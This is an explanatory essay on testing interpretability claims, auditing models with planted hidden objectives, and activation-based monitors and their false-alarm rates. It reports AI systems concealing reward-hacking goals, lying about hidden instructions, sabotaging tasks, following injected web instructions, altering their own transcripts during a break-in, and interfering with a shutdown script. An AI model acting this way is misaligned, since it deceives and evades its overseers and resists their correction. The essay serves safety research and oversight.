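*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. In Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, circuits made of different parts could be interchangeable, doing the same job. If so, two analysts who produce different diagrams may still agree on what matters. Mahale's circuits were not interchangeable, since their functional agreement was barely above chance. But one study varied the inputs and the other varied the analyst's settings, so both findings could be right. Neither study covers a model close in size to the ones that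 companies now sell.

### Making the prediction first

An explanation is more useful if it rules out some results before the experiment. The weakest way to do this is to predict what happens on new inputs of the same kind. The probe for evaluation awareness would have passed that test easily, but it failed when Devbunova changed the format of the inputs and kept their purpose, because the labels "this is a test" and "this looks like an exam" then predicted different results.

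Interventions also need a specific prediction. Predicting only that the answer will change is a weak test, because damaging almost any important part of a model will change something. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" inside Sonnet, they predicted that its answers would change to "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia", which random damage would be unlikely to produce.

The usual control is to repeat the intervention on randomly chosen neurons. Yavuz shows how an empty explanation can pass this control. In a model that answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities, zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random ones had no effect. The result also held on new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from questions about other countries hardly changed the preference, because those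 values were nearly the same whatever the question was. The model depended on these neurons, even though they carried almost no information about particular capitals.

If the claim is about content, swapping in values from another input is therefore a better control than zeroing alone. It also shows how much of an effect comes simply from disrupting the computation. In the two-step questions, activations from an unrelated question also substantially lowered the preference for the right answer, so only part of the shift from Scar to Simba came from the information about Simba.

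### Anthropic's auditing game

All these tests are limited because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can get around this by planting a property in a model and asking other people to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues), published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes a contest of this kind.

The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had been trained on descriptions of 52 made-up flaws in reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. According to the fictional research, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, however unsuitable, and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the flaws and for not revealing why. It then exploited the other five as well, and sometimes exploited a new flaw when a news article in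 the prompt mentioned one. The researchers concluded that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly, beyond the 47 specific habits. Anthropic later used a similar model to test natural language autoencoders.

Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. Marks and colleagues timed how long each took to discover that the model knew about the flaws:

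| Team | Access | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | 1.5 | 1.5 | Found it with an SAE feature |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | 11 | 31 | Found it with forced openings and an SAE feature |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | 6 | 10 | Found it with forced openings and keyword search |
| 4 | Chat access only | 14+ | 70+ | Failed |

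Team 1 succeeded because one researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours and looked at which features became active. After checking nearly 200 features, the researcher found one that was most active on the planted documents in the training data. Those documents made up only one in 10,000 of the texts provided.

Team 3 made the model begin its reply with a supposedly private note that included "I should remember not to mention", and let it finish the sentence. Some of the continuations referred to reward models and to an Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for. The team had already found the documents slightly earlier by coincidence, through a made-up name that the model often used. Team 3 never used its access to the weights, so its main advantage over Team 4 was access to the training data.

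A later check made the SAE's success less convincing. Marks and colleagues gave Team 1's sentence to a simple search program that ranks documents by similarity of meaning and does not use the audited model. A planted document ranked 20th. The SAE feature might therefore have matched the topic of the sentence without revealing any hidden knowledge.

SAEs did better in further tests. Features about the flaws were active even when the model was only demonstrating a flaw, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and the search program usually failed on such examples. The researchers also looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model has written anything. Of the 83 features that were active there more than 90% of the time, two were about flaws in reward models. This is decent evidence that the SAE had found something about the model itself, though the researchers already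 knew the secret when they ran these checks.

Four teams of different sizes are too few to rank the methods. The planted documents also stated the secret outright, which made the search much easier than it would be for a bad habit a model had learned from thousands of unremarkable examples.

### Fifty-six planted secrets

The same people can't play an auditing game twice, because they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One behaviour was to quietly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was to give Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, through documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. They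 made one model for each combination, 56 in total.

The investigator could chat with the target model and use one extra tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. In the best tools, a helper model wrote many varied prompts, such as the beginnings of documents for the target to complete, and showed the investigator the results. None of these tools looked inside the target. Success rose to 58% with document completion and to just over 50% with two similar tools.

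Interpretability tools did worse. On the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, five such tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by more than three points. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. Steering towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to things they didn't do.

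The SAE had one striking success, with a model trained to be sceptical of AI laws. It showed features for AI regulation and criticism of government, and the investigator identified the behaviour in 8 runs out of 16, compared with 1 without the SAE. In another model, trained to cheat on programming tests, the SAE showed features for competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

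So the investigator caused some of the failures. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tool and agent, and think it may narrow as agents improve. The benchmark also didn't include the J-lens or natural language autoencoders. Even so, an auditor with limited time should probably begin with many varied prompts. The benchmark can't show which tools would find a fault that nobody planted, because the narrow training used to plant faults tends to leave unusually clear traces.

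### Features without a name

Most of these tests work even if a feature has no name. Suppose an SAE has found the texture that the imaginary biopsy program detects, and lists it as feature 4,107. Researchers can check that random copies of the program don't produce similar features. They can predict that the program's score will rise by two points whenever the feature is active, and test this on new scans. They can also add the feature's direction to other scans' activations, or swap in its value from another patient, and check whether the score changes by the same two points. To test the SAE itself, they can add an invisible pattern to scans, much as Ilyas and colleagues did with photographs, train a second program on them, and see whether the SAE finds the pattern.

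Researchers can establish that feature 4,107 exists and how it affects the score, but without a name for it, they don't know what activates it. They have to run the program on each new scan to find out whether the feature will be active. By contrast, someone who knows that a feature means "Golden Gate Bridge" can tell from a sentence alone whether it should respond. If a hospital bought a new scanner whose images happened to contain the texture that activates feature 4,107, nobody would predict the errors. Teaching people the concept, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero's concepts, would solve this if anyone could learn it.

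### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Philosophers were arguing about how to interpret an unfamiliar mind long before researchers tried to read neural networks. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and pointing can't settle which, because one is never present without the other. The linguist could ask whether this is the *same* gavagai as before, but that requires translating other words, and the linguist can adjust those translations to suit either meaning. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

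An interpretability researcher can record and change any activation in a model, whereas Quine's linguist can only watch and listen. This access solves many problems. Checking every sum was enough to correct the label on Haiku's arithmetic feature, and setting *A* to 1 exposed the loan program. But even with complete access to the XOR network, thousands of explanations passed the tests researchers normally use. And no experiment could tell a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge from a feature for all of the bridge's parts. Quine's problem remains for labels, though it rarely matters there because both labels predict the same behaviour.

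Donald Davidson thought that an interpreter has to begin with charity, by assuming that the speaker mostly believes true things and reasons sensibly, because otherwise any sentence could mean anything. He also argued, in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), that we could have no reason to call something a language if we could translate none of it. This is a fair challenge to claims about utterly alien thoughts, but less of one to claims about feature 4,107, since we can show that the texture changes the program's score without treating it as a belief. Charity can also mislead researchers about mechanisms, as it seems to have done when Anthropic's researchers expected Haiku to check the colour of a banana the way a sensible person would.

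Daniel Dennett's view is the closest to current practice. He holds that something has beliefs and goals if treating it as though it does lets us predict it well. "Real Patterns" (1991) adds that a pattern is real if it describes the data more briefly than listing every detail, even if the description makes some mistakes. Two people may pick out different patterns in the same behaviour, with different mistakes, and there may be no deeper fact about who is right. Marks and colleagues similarly define a model's objective as what its behaviour is consistent with across many situations, whether or not anything inside the model represents that objective. Their model exploited flaws it had not been trained to exploit, and Dennett would count predicting this in favour of saying that it has the objective.

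Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also connect understanding with compression, but they ask for more than Dennett does. They require a mechanistic explanation to be about the model itself, refer to things that are really in it, trace causes step by step, and be open to refutation. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. "Only *A*" is behaviourally faithful to the loan program but leaves out a part of it.

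Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has one ideal explanation. This can be consistent with the counts of Méloux and colleagues, because there may be one true account even if no practical test can identify it. *Dead Salmons* points out that anyone who believes in a single true algorithm has the most reason to worry about this, and recommends reporting every explanation that the evidence allows. For a large model that report would be very long, but even a statement that two routes were both possible would have kept the engineer from deleting *A*.

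### Explanations that only another AI can use

A second AI might be able to predict from a scan whether feature 4,107 will be active, which the radiologists can't do. It might pass all the tests above and still be unable to explain how. Whether this counts as understanding depends on whether the second AI or people are supposed to understand the feature.

The case for saying yes is that understanding is shown by what someone can do. Sharkey and colleagues' standard is the ability to predict or control a network's behaviour, and it does not mention people. In *Dead Salmons*, an explanation is a smaller model that answers questions about a larger one. If the second AI correctly predicts which scans the program will misjudge, it is reasonable to say that it understands the program, even though it isn't human.

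The objection is that the people in charge still wouldn't understand the model, and would have one more network they can't read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, which we can trust only on the oracle's record. They say that mechanistic interpretability depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise, which they call explanatory optimism. *Dead Salmons* adds that people can follow only a handful of interacting parts in their heads, so a correct explanation may still give no insight.

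A good track record is valuable, and hospitals already rely on instruments that few doctors could explain. But a track record covers only past situations, and an explanation is most useful in new ones, such as after a hospital changes its scanner. For some decisions, a track record is also not enough. Mahale notes that European law gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part AI played in certain decisions about them. A woman who asks why she was refused a loan has not received such an explanation if only another machine can follow the answer.

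## The comparison with weather forecasting

A second AI that predicted the biopsy program's mistakes without explaining them would be doing roughly what a weather forecaster does. Forecasters can warn of a storm without following every molecule in the atmosphere. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this comparison to argue against tracing a model's reasoning part by part. The article also notes that few psychologists explain behavior by working out what each neuron contributed.

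Ayonrinde and Jaburi also bring up the weather, but as something to explain, whereas AI Frontiers treats it as something people can forecast while leaving most of the details unexplained. They compare an interpretability researcher to a physicist who observes a natural system such as the weather and looks for an explanation that would let people understand, predict and perhaps steer it. They call interpretability "the Strange Science" because researchers already know every number in a network exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still don't understand the whole.

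### A few numbers for a whole atmosphere

One argument in AI Frontiers is about size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person could keep in mind would take up about a kilobyte, a billionth as much. If an explanation that short captured everything the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. The article adds that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, so the overall pattern seems to matter more than any one part.

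The article also warns that short explanations leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a fair criticism of a one-paragraph summary, but it applies at least as well to the alternative the article recommends, because a single number for "honesty" leaves out far more than a circuit of 200 neurons does.

Broad quantities work extremely well for a gas, because a simple law connects them:

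pressure × volume = amount of gas × constant × temperature

Heating a sealed tank of gas from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure by 10%, whatever the individual molecules do. *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) quotes a group of ecologists who say this works because a very large number of separate interactions average out. The ecologists doubt that most ecosystems are like this, because local events can affect the whole system. They might be able to predict a forest's overall mix of species, but not which tree will fill a particular gap.

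If a few quantities summed up a language model's state this well, we could call their values its internal weather. Forecasting from them would be especially attractive if the model's concepts were unfamiliar, because a forecaster can use any variable that is reliably connected with later behaviour, even one known only by a number, such as feature 4,107.

### Reading from the top down

An AI Frontiers article recommends representation engineering, which starts from patterns across many neurons rather than from individual neurons or circuits. Representation reading is the part of the method that measures a model's state. The article's author has worked on representation engineering and reports using it to make models more honest and harder to attack.

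As with a probe or an emotion vector, researchers compare activations from prompts that differ in one broad concept, such as honesty or fear. At each layer, the direction along which the differences between paired prompts vary most becomes the reading direction. Readings at every layer and token of a new text form a grid, which researchers usually display as a coloured map.

*Do Language Models have Emotions?* (NP-Easy-Alignment, 2026) includes a map like this for six emotions in a very small Qwen model. One of the prompts for anger was a request for the thoughts of someone who had waited 40 minutes in a queue and was confronting a person who had cut in. The map shows which layers anger appears in and how strong it is in each.

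The method has the same weaknesses as a probe but a different purpose. Someone reading from the top down wants to follow a few quantities through a whole conversation without working out which circuit produced them.

### What a forecast would need

To turn a reading of 3.6 for "desperate" into a forecast, a forecaster would have to attach a probability to it, such as "When the reading is this high, the model cheats in 20% of cases", and later count how often the model cheated. If it cheated in half of the cases that got a forecast of 20%, the forecast probability was too low, even if the model cheated more often at higher readings.

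Meteorologists learned early that a record of rare events can look much better than it is. In 1884, John Finley of the US Army's weather service tested a method for predicting whether tornadoes would strike particular districts:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Critics soon pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes, and 72 of the 100 warnings were false alarms, which are more useful figures than overall accuracy. A record for an AI monitor would also have to include both how many real problems it caught and how many of its warnings were false.

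Most monitors for AI models have an easier task than Finley's. They estimate whether a message is harmful or an agent is misbehaving now, much as a rain radar detects current rain rather than predicting it.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose a company handles a million conversations, 100 of them dangerous, and has a monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

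| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous conversations | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 harmless conversations | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The share of alarms that are real is

90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

so investigators would go through about 111 false alarms for every real one. Improving detection hardly helps. Even if the monitor caught all 100, only 1% of the alarms would be real. To make half of them real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000.

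The monitor is still useful. An alarm raises the probability that a conversation is dangerous about 90-fold, from 0.01% to 0.9%, which is enough to justify a quick second check. If a second monitor with the same error rates checked only the flagged conversations, it would flag 81 dangerous ones and about 100 harmless ones, so 45% of its alarms would be real. This assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both were trained on similar examples. For instance, both could easily wrongly flag a security researcher's harmless question about malware.

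Agents make the problem worse, because a long task gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the formula for *n* independent checks that each have a false-alarm rate of *p*:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If checks are independent, a false-alarm rate of 5% per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten checks and a 64% chance over twenty. Checks within one task are rarely independent, so the true chance for ten could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. A company therefore has to measure how often tasks raise a false alarm, because somebody has to stop and investigate whenever one does.

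### How well monitors perform

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites promising studies from 2025 in which probes used as monitors detected high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and with less compute than classifiers that read the text.

The strongest recent results come from much larger training sets. For *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, about half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. They tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do something else. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", answered it "Yes" in one copy of the transcript and "No" in another, and compared the probe's scores on the two copies.

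On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions. On another set, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The advantage was larger at low false-alarm rates, which matter most. With false alarms limited to 1% of steps, one probe on the largest Qwen model detected 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than a text monitor built on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model.

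These numbers are impressive, but the text monitors could not see the agents' written reasoning. The researchers set each threshold using the test data, so results would probably be somewhat worse in live use, and the researchers warn that false alarms may be a problem there. The agents had also been told to misbehave, and the internal computations of a model that misbehaves unprompted might be different.

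Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a monitor to detect when people use a model to attack computer systems. Their classifier has about 350,000 weights and reads the activations of a model with 501 billion. It keeps a running summary of the conversation, so its score for each token also depends on earlier tokens. They divided transcripts into short chunks and had language models label each chunk as harmful or not, so that the monitor could distinguish a harmful request from the refusal that followed.

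The monitor caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and slowed the model's output by 0.6%. A text monitor, also built on Kimi K3, caught 72.7%. Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that testers had adapted to get past the model's defences. The estimated success rate of these attacks fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, if every attack flagged by the end of the response counts as blocked.

But they set the threshold to allow false alarms on up to 5% of harmless transcripts. At that rate, the company with a million conversations would get about 50,000 false alarms and 93 real ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the harmless transcripts in the test were deliberately difficult, and an ordinary request for a recipe is much less likely to set off an alarm about hacking. Someone would have to run the monitor on ordinary traffic and publish the false alarm rate to show how large the difference is.

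### A high score and no detections

Gao's audit is the most useful corrective to results like these, because it fixed each monitor's threshold before looking at the test data:

| What the monitor had to judge | AUROC | Caught at the 5% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a message describes a high-stakes situation | 0.957 | 64.2% |
| Whether a model is about to refuse a request | 0.935 | 71.9% |
| Whether an agent will obey instructions planted by an attacker | 0.922 | 0 of 38 cases |

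The monitors in the first two rows used both activations and the visible text, while the one in the third row used only activations. The third is also the closest to a real forecast of harm. The agent had just read a web page or file containing hidden instructions, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow them in any of its next ten attempts at the task.

A monitor can rank cases this well and still catch nothing. Suppose there are 100 harmless cases and ten dangerous ones. Seven of the harmless cases get the highest scores, the ten dangerous ones come next, and the other 93 harmless cases come last. A random dangerous case then scores higher than a random harmless one 93% of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.93. But if the threshold is set to allow five false alarms, the monitor flags five of the seven top-scoring harmless cases and none of the dangerous ones.

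The thresholds also gave more false alarms in the test than intended. They had been set on separate data to give false alarms in 10% of cases, but gave them in 18.7% to 20%. Gao had planned for at least 40 dangerous cases and got 38, so Gao treats the whole result as provisional.

In a further test, with an agent working in customer-management software, Gao declined to set a threshold with only 23 independent harmless cases, because that was too few to show that false alarms would be rare. If the threshold is the highest score among *m* harmless cases, and more than 5% of all harmless cases would score above it, the chance that none of the *m* did is less than 0.95ᵐ. This drops below 5% only when *m* reaches 59. By the same reasoning, a 10% limit requires 29 cases, and the limit of 1 in 11,000 from the earlier example requires about 33,000. A company with millions of users could collect that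 many harmless conversations, but it would have far more trouble finding enough dangerous ones to measure what the monitor misses.

Gao also objects on more theoretical grounds that activations are calculated from the text, so in principle anyone with the full text and unlimited computing power could predict just as well without them. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked two models about the same hidden goal, and both denied having it in the same way, though only one was lying. It was impossible to tell which from the text, but their probe caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. This is compatible with Gao's argument because activations depend on the weights as well as the text, and the two models had different weights.

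Even here, a simpler method was about as accurate across eight models with hidden goals. It compared how likely each model was to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it had told the truth.

### No equations for tomorrow

Meteorologists use the laws of physics to forecast the weather without tracking individual molecules. Their computer models divide the atmosphere into cells and use the laws of motion and heat to calculate how the pressure, temperature and wind in each cell will change over the next few minutes. The models repeat this calculation until the forecast extends a week ahead. Pressure is useful to measure because the equations connect it with tomorrow's wind.

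Nobody has an equation that predicts, from a model's current "desperate" reading, what the reading will be 1,000 tokens later or how likely the model is to cheat. Researchers can measure such relationships one at a time, but those found in one model may not hold in another. They can also reverse within the same model. For example, a little anger made Claude more likely to commit blackmail, but a lot made it less likely.

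A model's parts also probably don't average out as molecules do. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend a fictional company called Bird Labs to anyone who wanted to rent computer chips, and to deny doing so, but only when its instructions described the user as a business customer. For those users, the probe caught 94% of the false denials with a 2% false alarm rate. For users on the free plan, it flagged 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one that in some sense "believes" it has no hidden goal. A reading from the free plan would therefore not have helped predict what the model did for a business customer, even though the two cases differed only by a short piece of text.

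The lack of feedback is just as serious. A forecaster who predicts rain for Tuesday finds out on Tuesday whether the forecast was right. The most serious AI failures provide very few events to learn from, and the monitors may not have been running when they happened. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the evidence investigators had after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' own reasoning, and they found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. As far as the published reports show, nobody recorded the main model's activations. OpenAI has said that its current monitor of written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but nobody can say whether an activation monitor would have done the same.

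Smaller failures happen often enough for developers to score their forecasts. Coding agents cheat on tests and delete files they shouldn't, so a developer could estimate the probability of a failure before each risky step and check the outcome within minutes. Weather forecasters likewise get most of their practice from ordinary rain. Only a record of larger incidents could show whether skill at predicting deleted files carries over to something like the July attack.

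Training can also change what a monitor reads, whereas no storm ever learned to keep the barometer steady.

### Forecasts without physics

A good reply to the objection about equations is that weather forecasters no longer depend on them completely. Neural networks trained on past weather, without being given the laws of motion, can now forecast several days ahead about as well as physics-based models. A network might similarly learn to forecast a language model's behaviour from the model's activations, even if nobody has a theory of language models.

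The reply is convincing about theory, but it makes the shortage of records look worse. The forecasting networks learned from decades of observations covering the whole planet, with physics-based models filling in places without measurements, and there is no such archive of AI systems going wrong.

A network that has not learned the underlying law may also fail in new situations. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* describes an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits and trained a transformer on them. The transformer predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to work out the forces between the bodies, its answers were nonsense, and the implied law of gravity changed depending on which part of the data they looked at. The network had learned shortcuts that worked for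 solar systems like those it had seen but, according to the article, it could never send a rocket to the moon.

Forecasters deal with a chaotic atmosphere partly by learning when to trust a forecast. In *Identifying Opportunities for Skillful Weather Prediction with Interpretable Neural Networks*, Barnes, Toms and colleagues (2020) trained networks to use the climate states that make later weather more predictable. They also mapped which regions of the input mattered most to each prediction, and considered these maps far more valuable to earth scientists than the forecasts because the maps pointed to physical causes. An AI monitor could similarly give a probability only when the model is in a state where past forecasts have been reliable. Gao's monitor did something like this when it did not set a threshold.

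*The limited upside of interpretability* is more pessimistic. It argues that running a complex system is often the quickest way to find out what it will do, and that a simplified model can reliably answer only a few broad questions. Running the system is a poor way to find out whether it will do something catastrophic. Erik, a commenter on the post, replied that broad questions may be the ones that matter. We can't predict AlphaZero's next move without running it, but anyone who understood roughly how it works could predict that it will win. Erik also thinks detailed study could help with predictions like this, for instance by finding a computation that checks whether the AI is still in a test. If so, researchers don't have to choose between studying circuits and making forecasts.

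### What to do with an alarm

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much they should try to understand. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an "MRI for AI" that he hoped to have within five to ten years. He argues that understanding how models operate is overridingly important, partly because, he says, we can't otherwise judge whether an AI is sentient. AI Frontiers responds that the MRI comparison supports the top-down approach. An MRI scan shows which areas of the brain are busy during a task, and doctors don't use it to follow a thought from neuron to neuron.

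Neel Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer whole models, but he told Wiblin in a July 2025 podcast interview that this ambition is probably dead. He now expects interpretability to be moderately useful, and thinks finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would still be a great help. He would combine interpretability with other safeguards, so that one catches what another misses. If three safeguards each missed 10% of dangerous actions and their failures were independent, together they would miss one in 1,000.

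In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress. His talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* recommends proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a future danger. One example would be measuring the share of deleted files that an alarm catches.

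Anthropic's team has made a similar move. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted much of its effort from explaining networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including monitors that read activations. Lindsey's main reasons are that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative and that real incidents need investigating. OpenAI's Pachocki wants monitors with access to activations for the first of these reasons. Anthropic's team will also study models at several levels of abstraction. The aim of explaining networks completely still has defenders, as Cammarata's optimism about readable neurons shows, but two of the best-known groups that pursued it now give it less priority.

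Partial tools are better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability may "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". The example with a million conversations seems to be an exception, because the probability of danger falls tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.001%, when the monitor raises no alarm. But that drop depends on the 90% detection rate, which nobody can measure for a form of deception that nobody has ever caught.

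In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask what anyone would do if the alarm went off. An alarm doesn't show how to build an AI that cares about good things. They compare this with models that make up facts. Everybody can see that problem, but no engineer knows exactly which mechanisms cause it or how to remove them. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that companies would stop, and they conclude that humanity should back away from building such systems.

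Meteorologists can't stop a hurricane either, but their warnings save lives because people can get out of the way. A warning about one conversation is useful in the same way, since a developer can block the reply or pause the agent. The objection is much stronger when warnings suggest that something is wrong with the model as a whole. Withdrawing the model would be expensive, and the developer would still have to train a replacement without knowing what went wrong with the first.

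Some causes are easy to find. Nanda told Wiblin about models that, while solving maths problems, had interfered with a script meant to shut them down, which looks like the sort of behaviour an alarm should catch. One of his colleagues read the models' reasoning and suspected that they were confused about whether finishing the problems mattered more than allowing the shutdown. When the team told them that the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting it.
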